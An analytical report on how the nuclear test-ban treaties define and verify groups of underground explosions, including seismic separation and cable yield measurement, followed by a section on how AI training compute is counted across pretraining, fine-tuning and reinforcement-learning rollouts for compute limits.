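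A cheat could also declare many small charges and make them weaker than stated, leaving room in the total for a large secret one. To make this harder, FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* allows no more than five charges with planned yields of 50 kt or less in any group planned to exceed 500 kt. Scowcroft had described a case of this kind in March, in which 20 to 30 charges declared at about 20 kt each would really yield less than 5 to 10 kt, hiding a secret explosion of about 300 kt. The restriction would not have prevented this, because the declared total in his example was 400 to 500 kt.

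But Scowcroft considered the scheme implausible. Observers or satellites might notice the preparations, the buried test would produce poor data, and the Soviets would have to explain why so many proven devices had failed at once. He argued that they could test at almost the same yield at their own weapon site, because measurements there were uncertain too, and that they would run less risk of detection.

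## The time and distance windows that define one explosion or one test

The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (PNET) limits one explosion to 150 kt and a group to 1.5 Mt. These limits work only if both countries can tell which explosions form a group. Under Article II, explosions form a group if no more than five seconds pass between one and the next, and if straight lines can connect all the emplacement points, where the charges sit underground. Each line must join two of these points and be no longer than 40 km.

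### How the conditions chain

Both conditions apply link by link, so they don't limit the time between the first and last shots or the distance between the farthest sites. Ten shots fired five seconds apart span nine intervals, so a single group can last 45 seconds. Ten sites in a line, each 40 km from the next, span 360 km. The distance links don't have to follow the firing order. The first two shots can be at opposite ends of the line if other charges in the group fill the space between them.

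A very small charge can therefore join two large groups. Suppose eight charges of 100 kt go off together at one place, and eight more go off at the same moment 80 km away. These two groups of 800 kt are both lawful if the other country can measure each charge. Adding a 1 kt charge halfway between them turns all 17 charges into one group of 1,601 kt, which is above the limit.

A single long gap has the opposite effect. If the largest proposed canal firing had used 20 charges of 150 kt, the engineers could have fired ten, waited six seconds and fired the other ten, making two groups of exactly 1.5 Mt each. The definition would have allowed this, although the second ten would have had to survive the shock from the first, which might have meant leaving a stretch of ground between the two rows.

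The other country can check most of this in advance. The protocol requires the country carrying out an explosion to announce each charge's planned firing time, to the nearest tenth of a second, at least two days ahead, and to report the actual time within ten days afterward.

### The fixed window at the test sites

The 1974 articles of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* limit the yield of any underground weapon test without saying what one test is. The 1990 protocol filled this gap. One test is either a single explosion at a test site, or two or more explosions there within a circle 2 km across and a total period of 0.1 second. The yield of the test is the sum of their yields. (An explosion, in turn, is the release of energy from one canister, which may hold several devices.)

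The time and distance limits apply to the whole group of explosions, not to each consecutive pair. Ten shots fired 0.05 seconds apart take 0.45 seconds in all, so they cannot be one test. A row of 20 canal charges about 260 m apart would be nearly 5 km long, too long to fit in the circle.

A fixed window can also leave it unclear where one test ends and the next begins. Suppose three shots of 60, 80 and 80 kt go off at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 seconds. The first two fit in the window and total 140 kt. The last two also fit and total 160 kt, but all three together do not fit. Most naturally read, the definition puts the second pair over the 150 kt limit, but it does not specify which test the middle shot belongs to. The PNET's chains avoid this problem because any two groups that share an explosion merge into one.

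When two tests each have a planned yield above 35 kt, the 1990 protocol allows a country to conduct them less than two seconds apart only if the other country agrees on how to verify them.

### Two 100 kt shots under both treaties

Counting shots together has very different consequences under the two treaties. At a test site, the combined yield has to stay within 150 kt, so a country that has released 300 kt cannot defend it as two lawful tests that happened to coincide. Elsewhere, a group of explosions totalling 300 kt can be lawful, but it is subject to closer scrutiny.

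Only the time between the two 100 kt shots changes in the table. The shots are within the same 2 km circle at a test site and no more than 40 km apart elsewhere.

| Time between shots | At a test site (TTBT) | Anywhere else (PNET) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | One test of 200 kt: unlawful | A 200 kt group: lawful only if the other country can identify and measure each shot |
| 1 second | Two tests of 100 kt: lawful only with agreed verification | The same 200 kt group |
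| 3 seconds | Two tests of 100 kt: lawful | The same 200 kt group |
| 6 seconds | Two tests of 100 kt: lawful | Two explosions of 100 kt: lawful |

Distance can change the count as much as time can. If two shots at a test site are 0.05 seconds apart but 3 km from each other, they are two tests, and the countries have to agree on verification. Outside the test sites, two simultaneous shots 50 km apart are separate explosions, unless a third charge close enough to both links them into one group.

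Under either treaty, a country that can wait a few seconds between shots is better off if they count separately. The group limit helps only those who must fire several charges at once, as canal builders do.

### Energy outside the windows

Neither treaty limits the total energy of separate shots. Outside the test sites, a country could fire a hundred charges of 150 kt at six-second intervals and release 15 Mt in just under ten minutes. Under the PNET, these would count as a hundred explosions, each exactly at the 150 kt limit. The TTBT requires each country to keep the number of its weapon tests "to a minimum", but sets no specific number.

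In 1984 the Soviet Union conducted 14 underground tests at Semipalatinsk with a combined yield of 1,130 kt, according to the *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, a set of statistics based on the official Russian list. That is more than seven times the 150 kt limit for one test, but the total broke no limit. On 24 September 1983, Soviet engineers at Astrakhan fired six 8.5 kt charges at five-minute intervals to make underground caverns, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a working paper from an American environmental group. The intervals were 60 times as long as the PNET allows within a group, so by its definition these were six explosions.

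For weapons, it makes sense not to limit the total yield across tests, because ten tests at 150 kt do not show a designer how a 1.5 Mt weapon performs. The windows would work less well for a limit on fallout, because long-lived debris from separate tests builds up.

### What distant seismometers could separate

The State Department told NATO allies in 1976 that a group under the PNET consists of explosions so close in distance and time that "teleseismic means", or seismometers thousands of kilometers away, cannot reliably tell them apart and measure each one. Each country can estimate the yields of two shots from home if they are clearly separate on distant instruments, but otherwise it needs help at the site. The size of the PNET's windows has little to do with canals. A much smaller window would have covered charges in a row, which are a few hundred meters apart and go off together.

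An explosion's seismic signal lasts much longer than the explosion, so the signals from two shots fired in quick succession overlap. Lambert, Bache and Savino (1977), in *Simulation and Decomposition of Multiple Explosions*, studied how close together two shots could be before this became a problem. They took recordings of single explosions in Nevada, shifted copies by a known delay and added them up to imitate several explosions. They then filtered the result into narrow frequency bands and looked for separate peaks.

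The peaks began to separate at a frequency of roughly

f = 3.5 / T

where T is the time in seconds between the arriving signals and f is in cycles per second (hertz). One of their simulations imitated a row of three charges of around 150 kt, spaced 355 m apart. To a station in line with the row, the signals arrived 0.093 seconds apart. The formula gives 38 hertz, and the three peaks became visible at about 40.

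Instruments near the site can record such high frequencies, but the ground absorbs them over long distances. With recordings from a single distant station, Lambert and colleagues could not separate explosions less than two seconds apart. Even near the site, they had trouble when they used more realistic recordings, in which each shot's signal had taken a different path. Their estimates of relative size were typically off by about a factor of two. They missed one shot that came 0.05 seconds after another, and one that arrived just as ground thrown up by an earlier explosion was falling back.

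Their study came out a year after the signing, so the negotiators cannot have taken the five-second figure from it. But the study suggests that the figure included a reasonable margin.

The 40 km limit may have a similar explanation. The first waves from a distant explosion rise steeply to the surface, so they sweep across it at an apparent speed of very roughly 13 to 25 km per second. If two charges 40 km apart go off together, their signals reach a distant station in line with them only about 1.6 to 3 seconds apart, and reach a station off to the side almost together. Separating the charges by 40 km therefore affects arrival times at most about as much as firing one of them two or three seconds late.

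The Soviet record is a rough check on these figures. The *General Summary* lists 17 pairs of tests at Semipalatinsk within about ten seconds of each other. Western seismologists had noticed both tests in only four of these pairs according to its table, or five according to its text. The tests in the table's four pairs were between 4.8 and 10 seconds apart. In another case, in January 1974, Western agencies distinguished two shots 4.4 seconds apart. So five seconds was close to the shortest interval at which distant stations had actually separated Soviet shots.

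This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the missed tests were below 20 kt and a larger test might have masked their signals at any short interval. An exception occurred on 29 March 1977, when Western networks recorded a test at Degelen, one part of the site, but missed another at Murzhik with a yield between 20 and 150 kt.

Seismologists later got better at recognizing when a signal came from more than one explosion. In *Seismic P-waves from Novaya Zemlya explosions*, Stewart and Marshall examined a signal whose shape changed with the direction of the recording station, except in waves that had gone almost straight down and bounced off the Earth's core. They concluded that two explosions had gone off simultaneously about 7 km apart. Under the 1990 definition these would be two tests, because they would not fit within the 2 km circle.

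Another method is to look for regularly spaced gaps in a signal's frequency spectrum. Two equal pulses T seconds apart reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, leaving gaps every 1/T hertz. For shots half a second apart, the gaps come every 2 hertz. *Source Multiplicity in Explosions* (1987) reports signs of multiple sources in presumed Soviet peaceful explosions recorded at NORSAR, a group of seismometers in Norway.

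But enforcing a limit on each explosion requires more than knowing that there were several. *Detection and location of multiple events by MARS* describes an attempt to analyze two explosions less than 1 km and half a second apart. Data from nine instruments within 1 km and four stations 240 to 400 km away clearly showed more than one explosion, but the times and locations were imprecise.

Lynch (1979), in *Analysis of the Superposition of Ground Motions from a Surface Row-Cratering Experiment*, calculated how much a country might gain by cheating in this way. Suppose it announces a 1,500 kt group but makes each charge 20 percent weaker than declared, which Lynch thought measurements at the site might not reveal. The declared charges then release 1,200 kt. If estimates from distant stations can also be off by 20 percent, a true total of 1,800 kt might pass as 1,500 kt. The country could then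 hide a 600 kt explosion, four times the limit for one shot. Lynch considered placing it 40 km from the declared charges, well outside the 20 km radius that the study assumed for seismometers at the site.

A window based on what instruments can separate may become outdated as the instruments improve. The PNET partly provides for this, since its joint commission can consider new technology and possible amendments. In 1990 the two governments rewrote the verification protocol but left the five-second and 40 km limits unchanged.

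### Counting tests and counting explosions

Each country's total also depends on whether tests or detonations are counted. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 American tests (including 28 joint tests with Britain) and 1,149 detonations. NRDC, using the official Russian list of 1996, gives 715 tests and 969 detonations for the Soviet Union.

| | Tests | Explosions | Tests with several explosions |
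|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1,149 | 63 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 969 | 145 |

The United States conducted 47 percent more tests than the Soviet Union but set off only 19 percent more explosions. Public comparisons often count tests, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* does.

The Soviet totals are fairly reliable. Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces a table from the Russian list with 796 devices in 559 military tests and 173 devices in 156 tests for peaceful purposes, for a total of 969 devices in 715 tests. The *General Summary* gives 967 explosions, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The 145 multiple tests must have included 399 explosions in all. NRDC gives 254, but that is the number of explosions beyond the first in each test.

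The counts of tests and explosions differ most at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. The *General Summary* counts 39 underground tests there but 133 explosions. Two of the tests, including the last Soviet test in October 1990, had eight explosions each.

At Semipalatinsk, the share of tests with several explosions rose from 16 percent (24 of 150) in 1966 to 1976 to 51 percent (86 of 169) in 1977 to 1989. The increase came just as the two countries began to observe the 150 kt limit, but it is unlikely to have been a way around the limit, because the yields in one test are added together. Combining explosions does reduce the number of tests, which countries are supposed to minimize under the TTBT. It may also have saved money on tunnels and instruments.

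The official counts don't follow the 1990 definition exactly. The U.S. Department of Energy kept events as separate tests if the government had originally classified them that way. On 23 September 1982 the United States fired Huron Landing and Diamond Ace simultaneously and announced them as two tests, though under the 1990 definition they would be one. The Russian list has an error in the other direction. It counts the two shots of January 1974 as one test, although they were 4.4 seconds apart, 44 times as long as the definition allows.

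## Measuring each explosion inside a group

Distant seismometers register only a group's total yield, so the other country's observers had to measure the separate charges at the site. The 1976 protocol let them use a cable in the hole with each charge to measure the explosions that the host (the country firing them) had declared. For the largest groups, they could also set up temporary seismometers to look for undeclared explosions.

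### A cable in each hole

The Americans called their cable instrument SLIFER, short for "Shorted Location Indication by Frequency of Electrical Resonance", according to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. Marcum, in *Status of PNE Negotiations*, describes a long coaxial cable that runs from a recorder at the surface down to the charge. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable progressively, starting at the end near the charge. This short-circuits the cable, which shortens its working length and changes the resonant frequency of its circuit. The recorder tracks the shock front by following that frequency. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the explosion. Marcum put the accuracy at 20 to 30 percent, far better than that of seismic instruments.

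This is called the hydrodynamic method because, close to the charge, the pressure is so high that rock flows like a liquid. There the shock follows a fairly simple rule:

R = k × W^(1/3)

Here R is the distance in meters at which the shock has slowed to some chosen speed, W is the yield in kilotons, and k depends on the speed and the rock. A charge eight times as powerful pushes the shock twice as far before it slows to the same speed. Because the yield depends on the cube of the distance, a 7 percent error in the distance becomes an error of about 23 percent in the yield.

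An error in k also distorts the result, so the host had to report the density, porosity, strength and water content of the rock around each charge. Observers could check this report against rock cores. The host also had to fill the hole near the charge with material at least 70 percent as dense as the surrounding rock. With less dense fill, the shock might have traveled up the hole and crushed the cable too early, making the charge look larger than it was and helping a host that had overstated the yield to avoid detection.

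The Soviets had a reason to keep the cable away from their devices, because it also picked up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which can reveal details of a device's design. According to Scowcroft (1976), in *PNE Verification Panel Meeting, March 5, 1976*, moving the cable back made the yield measurement less accurate without really removing this signal. The two delegations provisionally agreed that the distance from the bottom of the charge's canister would be 3.5 × W^(1/3) meters below 20 kt and 3 × W^(1/3) meters above that. This comes to 16 m for a 150 kt charge but only 6 m for a 5 kt charge. Since a canister could be 10 m long, the cable for any charge below about 37 kt might have started beside the canister instead of above it. Beside the canister, the shock probably had not yet settled into a simple shape.

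The American weapons laboratories wanted shorter canisters for small charges, with the cable ending 1 m above the top. For a 5 kt charge, this would have barely moved the cable but shortened the canister to 5.25 m. Washington had made this better cable rule its condition for a higher group limit, although the instructions in the State Department's records asked for it only up to 50 kt. But the protocol reproduced by FAS has the original formula for all yields, so the Soviets seem to have won the higher limit without accepting this rule. Washington may have accepted the protocol's restriction on small charges in large groups instead.

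Each side also worried that the other would tamper with the equipment. At the White House briefing on the day of the signing, Iklé said the visitors would bring two identical sets of instruments, and the host would choose one for use and take the other apart to look for hidden devices. The set in use would have two recorders, and a random draw would decide which one the visitors took home. Observers could watch the host lower each charge into its hole, but they could not look inside the canister.

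### Keeping the shots from spoiling each other's measurements

In a group, the shock from one charge can destroy another charge's cable before it has recorded anything useful. The 1976 protocol therefore required each charge to be at least 10 × W^(1/3) meters from any other charge's measuring equipment, using the yield of the larger charge in the pair. For 150 kt, this is 53 m. It also limited the time between the two explosions:

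t = (D − 10 × W^(1/3)) / 6

where t is the longest permitted interval in milliseconds and D is the distance in meters from one charge to the other's equipment. The 6 corresponds to a wave moving at 6 m per millisecond, a typical speed in hard rock. The later charge has to go off, and its cable has to record the shock, before the disturbance from the earlier one arrives.

Two 150 kt charges 260 m apart, roughly the average spacing planned for the canal, would have had to explode within about 34 milliseconds of each other. The rule suited canal builders, who wanted their charges to go off together anyway, but this interval is far shorter than the five seconds the treaty allows between shots in a group. Charges could explode five seconds apart only if they were placed about 30 km from each other.

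Oddly, this made two 100 kt charges 300 m apart lawful if the gap between explosions was very short or long, but not if it was in between. If they went off within 42 milliseconds of each other, they formed a 200 kt group that the other country could measure. If the gap was between 42 milliseconds and five seconds, they were still a group but broke the protocol's timing rule. If it was more than five seconds, they counted as separate explosions.

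Charges in the same hole needed a different rule, because the cable to the deeper charge runs past the shallower one. The protocol required the deepest charge to go off first, with at least W^(1/3) milliseconds between explosions, where W is the yield in kilotons of the largest charge in the hole. If that charge was 150 kt, the minimum gap was about 5 milliseconds.

### Listening for undeclared shots

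Subtracting the cable measurements of every declared charge from the total measured by distant seismometers could reveal a secret explosion, but measurement errors make this difficult. Suppose ten charges yield 100 kt each, and each cable measurement is typically off by 25 percent. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum is off by around 80 kt. If they have a common cause, such as a wrong figure for the density of the rock, the sum could be off by 250 kt, more than enough to hide a charge of 150 kt. The seismic estimate of the total also has an error.

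For groups above 500 kt, observers could therefore install a local seismic network. It could have five more stations than there were charges, all within 15 km of a point above one of the charges. The network could start operating 20 days before the host began putting charges in the ground and continue for up to three days after the explosion.

Scowcroft wrote that the network could detect either the initial signal of a hidden explosion some distance from the declared ones or the later collapse of the cavity it left. If the hidden charge was close by, for example underneath the array, the network could detect only the collapse and could not estimate the yield. Scowcroft found the network's contribution very hard to quantify, but thought this might make it a good deterrent, because a cheat would not know what it could detect either.

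### The steps in the 1976 protocol

The host's duties increased with the planned total yield. *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State* explains that the negotiators matched the level of checking to the opportunity for cheating. The duties in each row of the table are in addition to those in the rows above it.

| Planned total yield | What the 1976 protocol adds |
|---|---|
| Any | Purpose, location, date, yield and type of rock, at least 90 days before charges go into the ground |
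| Above 50 kt | The number of charges, the yield, depth and relative position of each, and the time between shots |
| Above 75 kt | A detailed description of the geology around each charge |
| Above 100 kt | 180 days' notice instead of 90, and site plans; observers if both countries think them appropriate |
| Above 150 kt | Observers by right, and measurement of every charge |
| Above 500 kt | A local seismic network by right, and no more than five charges of 50 kt or less |

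Because no single charge could legally exceed 150 kt, the protocol provided for cables only in group explosions. For a single charge declared at 140 kt, the other country had to rely on distant seismometers, the host's data and any observers the host agreed to admit.

For groups between 50 and 150 kt, the other country had no right to measure anything, but it received a description of each charge in advance. Within 90 days after the explosion, the host had to report the yield of each charge and the intervals between shots to the nearest millisecond.

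The treaty limits how many small charges a large group may contain. A group above 500 kt "shall not include more than five individual explosions, each of which has" a planned yield of 50 kt or less. This wording could also be read as limiting the whole group to five charges, none above 50 kt. But those charges would total at most 250 kt, so no group above 500 kt could comply, and the treaty's limit of 1.5 Mt would be pointless. A reporter at the White House briefing did this multiplication and asked about it, and Iklé answered that the group would also contain larger charges.

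Under this reading, a group of nine 100 kt charges and five 40 kt charges (1,100 kt in total) would be lawful, but a group of eight 100 kt charges and six 40 kt charges (1,040 kt in total) would not.

### Consent under the 1990 protocol

The new protocol to the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, which entered into force with the treaty in 1990, lowered most of the thresholds for checking.

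| | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 90 days, or 180 above 100 kt | 180 days above 35 kt |
| On-site checks without measurement | By agreement from 100 to 150 kt | By right above 35 kt |
| Cable measurement | Groups above 150 kt | Single explosions and groups above 50 kt |
| Local seismic network | Groups above 500 kt | Groups above 150 kt |
| Maximum number of stations | Number of charges plus 5 | Number of charges plus 8 |
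| End of the cable | 3 or 3.5 × W^(1/3) m from the bottom of the canister | 3 m from the end of the canister nearest the entrance |
| Who installs the cable | The host, with observers watching | The visitors, with the host watching |
| Groups above 150 kt | Lawful if the host follows the protocol | Lawful only after both countries agree on specific procedures |

The cable now ended a fixed distance beyond the canister, as the American laboratories had wanted in 1976, but at 3 m instead of 1 m. The visitors could also use the electromagnetic pulse, which had worried the Soviets, as a timing signal. But for explosions of 35 kt or less, the host now had to provide little more than the firing time.

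The last row of the table matters most for the group rule. Under the 1976 protocol, a host that wanted to fire a 1 Mt group knew in advance that it had to give notice, supply the data, admit the observers and space the charges by formula. The other country had no general right to refuse, though the two still had to agree on practical matters such as where to put the seismometers, and an uncooperative partner could perhaps have caused delays there.

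The 1990 protocol prohibits any group above 150 kt unless the two countries first agree on specific procedures for identifying and measuring each explosion. The clause sets no deadline for agreement, so either country could block the other's large groups indefinitely by rejecting every proposed procedure. The Soviet offer of 1975 on single charges above 150 kt would have given the United States a similar veto. The treaty's articles still allowed groups of up to 1.5 Mt, but a country could no longer conduct one above 150 kt without the other's consent.

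The new protocol also dropped the formula for the time between shots and the limit of five small charges. Instead, it requires that no explosion in a group interfere with the measurement of another, and leaves the details of large groups to the agreement on procedures. This was probably sensible. The Soviet Union had fired its last peaceful explosion in September 1988, and neither country expected to fire a large group, so there was little reason to negotiate detailed rules for one.

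Consent did not guarantee a successful measurement. The host did not have to postpone an explosion if the visitors' equipment failed, unless the host had caused the failure.

### No group large enough to measure

Nordyke's tables list 75 Soviet peaceful explosions after 31 March 1976, the date from which the treaty was meant to apply. None was a group explosion with a total yield above 150 kt. The largest was a single charge of 103 kt, fired in salt north of Astrakhan in December 1978.

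Only two of the 75 used more than one charge. In October 1979 the Soviets fired two charges in one hole in the same salt field, listed at 33 kt, and in August 1984 they fired two charges of 1.8 kt to break up ore near Kirovsk in the far north. Several other series went off at intervals of four or five minutes, too far apart to be groups. Counting each series as a group would not change the answer, because the largest, in September 1983, totaled 51 kt. The total fired on any one day, across all locations, never exceeded 103 kt.

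The canal salvo that Scowcroft described as ready in March 1976 does not appear in the tables. It was below 100 kt, so the 1976 protocol would have required only an exchange of data if the Soviets had fired it.

Nordyke concludes that neither country ever carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to trigger the treaty's on-site provisions. The 103 kt charge came closest. It was in the range where the 1976 protocol allowed observers by agreement, but the treaty was not yet in force. Under the lower thresholds of 1990, cable measurement would have been allowed for four of the 75 explosions, all single charges. So neither country ever used the treaty's procedures to separate a large group into its parts, and nobody found out whether the spacing formula, the cables and the seismic network would have worked together.

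Within months of the signing, Scowcroft told Ford in *Recent Soviet Nuclear Tests* that Soviet explosions on 4 and 29 July 1976 might have exceeded the 150 kt limit on single explosions. The first was at the Semipalatinsk weapon test site. The United States raised both with the Soviet ambassador on 5 August, according to the State Department's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State*. Nordyke lists one peaceful explosion on 29 July, a 58 kt charge in the salt field north of Astrakhan. If this was the explosion the Americans meant, and the Russian figure is right, their upper estimate was more than two and a half times the actual yield.

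Nordyke's figures for other shots in the same salt show how such an error could happen. Charges of 65 and 103 kt both registered a seismic magnitude of 6.0, while one of 73 kt registered 5.8. A cable would probably have settled the question about 29 July, but the 1976 protocol did not provide for one when only a single charge was fired.

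## How compute accumulates in one set of weights

The weight lineage of a set of weights is the chain of training steps that produced it. The total compute in a lineage is the sum of what each step used, but researchers count some kinds of step differently, especially in reinforcement learning. The worked example here is a model with 100 billion parameters (P = 10^11), all active on every token.

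### Pretraining and continued pretraining

Pretraining starts from random weights. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. The training program then works backward through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error.

Of the 6P operations per token in the formula C = 6PD, the forward pass takes about 2P and the backward pass about 4P. The backward pass costs twice as much because it involves two calculations of the forward pass's size: one finds the effect of each weight, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. Pretraining the example model on 10^13 tokens costs

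6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP

If a model is trained on the same text four times, those tokens count four times. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, counts them as two, to match how chip makers usually state speeds. It doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. The formula leaves out most of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which is small for short texts but grows with their length.

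Outsiders often don't know how many tokens a model was trained on. In those cases, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the chips' running time by their top speed and by a typical utilization of 30 to 50 percent. Even its most confident estimates may be off by a factor of three in either direction, so a model listed at 6×10^24 FLOP could have used 2×10^24 or 1.8×10^25.

Continued pretraining takes the same compute per token as pretraining. Another 10^12 tokens would add 6×10^23 FLOP to the example model, or 10 percent. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained this model further on data that was mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, in sequences of up to 256,000. In continued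 pretraining, the developer changes the data and usually gives the stage a new name, but the compute arithmetic has no boundary between the two stages.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. The compute is again about 6P per token. The training program usually scores only the answer, so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. But the model still processes the request, so counting only the answer tokens would underestimate the compute.

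Training after pretraining usually adds little compute. Fine-tuning the example model on 10^9 tokens would take 6×10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of its pretraining compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) for pretraining, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for all post-training. Post-training was 0.2 percent of the total, so counting it toward a limit would have made almost no difference.

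### Reinforcement learning and its rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the material it trains on. In the main experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model attempted 48 math problems at a time and wrote 16 answers, or rollouts, to each. The training program scores each rollout and compares the score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The program adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the group adds nothing to the update. Khatri and colleagues found that leaving such groups out of the update worked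 better.

Writing a rollout takes only forward passes, or about 2P operations per token. Training on it takes another 6P. The total is

C = 2PG + 6PT

where G is the number of tokens generated and T is the number trained on, counted again each time the program reuses them. If the example model generates 10^12 tokens, generation costs 2×10^23 FLOP. Training on all of them once costs 6×10^23, but training on a tenth of them costs only 6×10^22.

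| FLOP | All rollouts kept | A tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, updates only | 6×10^23 | 6×10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, with generation | 8×10^23 | 2.6×10^23 |
| Pretraining plus updates only | 6.6×10^24 | 6.06×10^24 |
| Pretraining plus updates and generation | 6.8×10^24 | 6.26×10^24 |

If the developer keeps a tenth of the generated tokens for training, leaving out generation misses 77 percent of the reinforcement learning compute but only about 3 percent of the model's total, because pretraining is so much larger. Whether generation counts matters more as reinforcement learning grows. If the developer generates 3×10^13 tokens and still keeps a tenth, the total is 7.8×10^24 FLOP without generation and 1.38×10^25 with it. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the training would be unlawful only if generation counted.

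Keeping a tenth is a realistic assumption. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with a model of about 8 billion parameters in which generation took 89 percent of the compute after the program had dropped groups with identical scores. By the formula, the model trained on about 4 tokens for every 100 it read or wrote while producing rollouts. The imbalance is greater on hard problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2P operations per token for every attempt needed to get one correct answer. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, finding a correct answer takes on average about 33 times as much compute as training on it once.

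A developer can also store rollouts and train on them repeatedly, as in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026). The paper distinguishes "learner FLOPs" from total compute. If the model trains on every rollout four times, generating the rollouts takes only 8 percent of the compute.

Researchers count even the simple case, in which the model trains on every rollout once, in at least four ways:

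| Operations per token | What the count includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6P | Updates, with no separate term for generation | *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) |
| 8P | Generation and updates | *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) |
| 10P | The same, plus a pass through a frozen reference model | *sGPO* (2026) |
| 12P | The same, plus a separate pass to recompute the probabilities of the rollout's tokens | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) |

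The reference model is usually an earlier copy of the model being trained, and the program uses it to keep the new weights from drifting too far. For 10^12 tokens, the four methods give totals from 6×10^23 to 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Part of this gap reflects real differences in how much computation training programs do. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses 10P for its own run and notes that a different implementation of the same step would take 12P. Its count leaves out validation, data preparation and the computation done by a separate model that judged the answers.

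That experiment also includes evolution strategies (ES), which trains a model without any backward pass. The program makes slightly altered copies of the weights, has them generate answers, and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well. All of the counted compute is generation, at 2P per token. If a limit covered only updates calculated by a backward pass, none of this training would count toward it.

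That is a strong reason to count rollouts, but counting them is awkward because generating text for training is the same computation as generating it for customers. The developer also may not own the machines that generate them. Cursor hired Fireworks AI to generate Composer 2's rollouts in clusters across the United States and Europe, while Cursor's own training program updated the weights elsewhere. In the example where a tenth of the rollouts are kept, an inspector who visited only the machines updating the weights would find less than a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute.

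### How much compute now follows pretraining

Soon after DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek applied much more reinforcement learning to the same base model to make R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put this at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the time spent on pretraining. The share of pretraining FLOP was probably lower, because chips spend more time waiting when they generate text. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, which would put the share of FLOP between 0.5 and 5 percent.

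Other developers were quickly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. One tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5 percent, and a second would raise it to nearly four times the pretraining compute.

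The highest published share comes from Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5. Cursor says that 85 percent of the model's total compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that divides the rest equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore used more than five times as much compute as went into the model it started from. A limit on each company's own compute would have counted only Cursor's 85 percent and left out the other 15 percent.

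Composer 2.5 may not be typical. Cursor's 85 percent may include continued pretraining, and the company did not have to spend compute on the original pretraining, so its choices are weak evidence of how a laboratory starting from scratch would divide its budget. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

The evidence is less direct for the largest American laboratories. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, as summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), fit this account. A higher score is better on the table's capability index, which combines many abilities, while a lower pretraining loss is better.

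| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of these at predicting text, but it scored below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140 while their losses stayed nearly the same. These figures don't show how much compute the later training took, and better data and methods could account for some of the gains.

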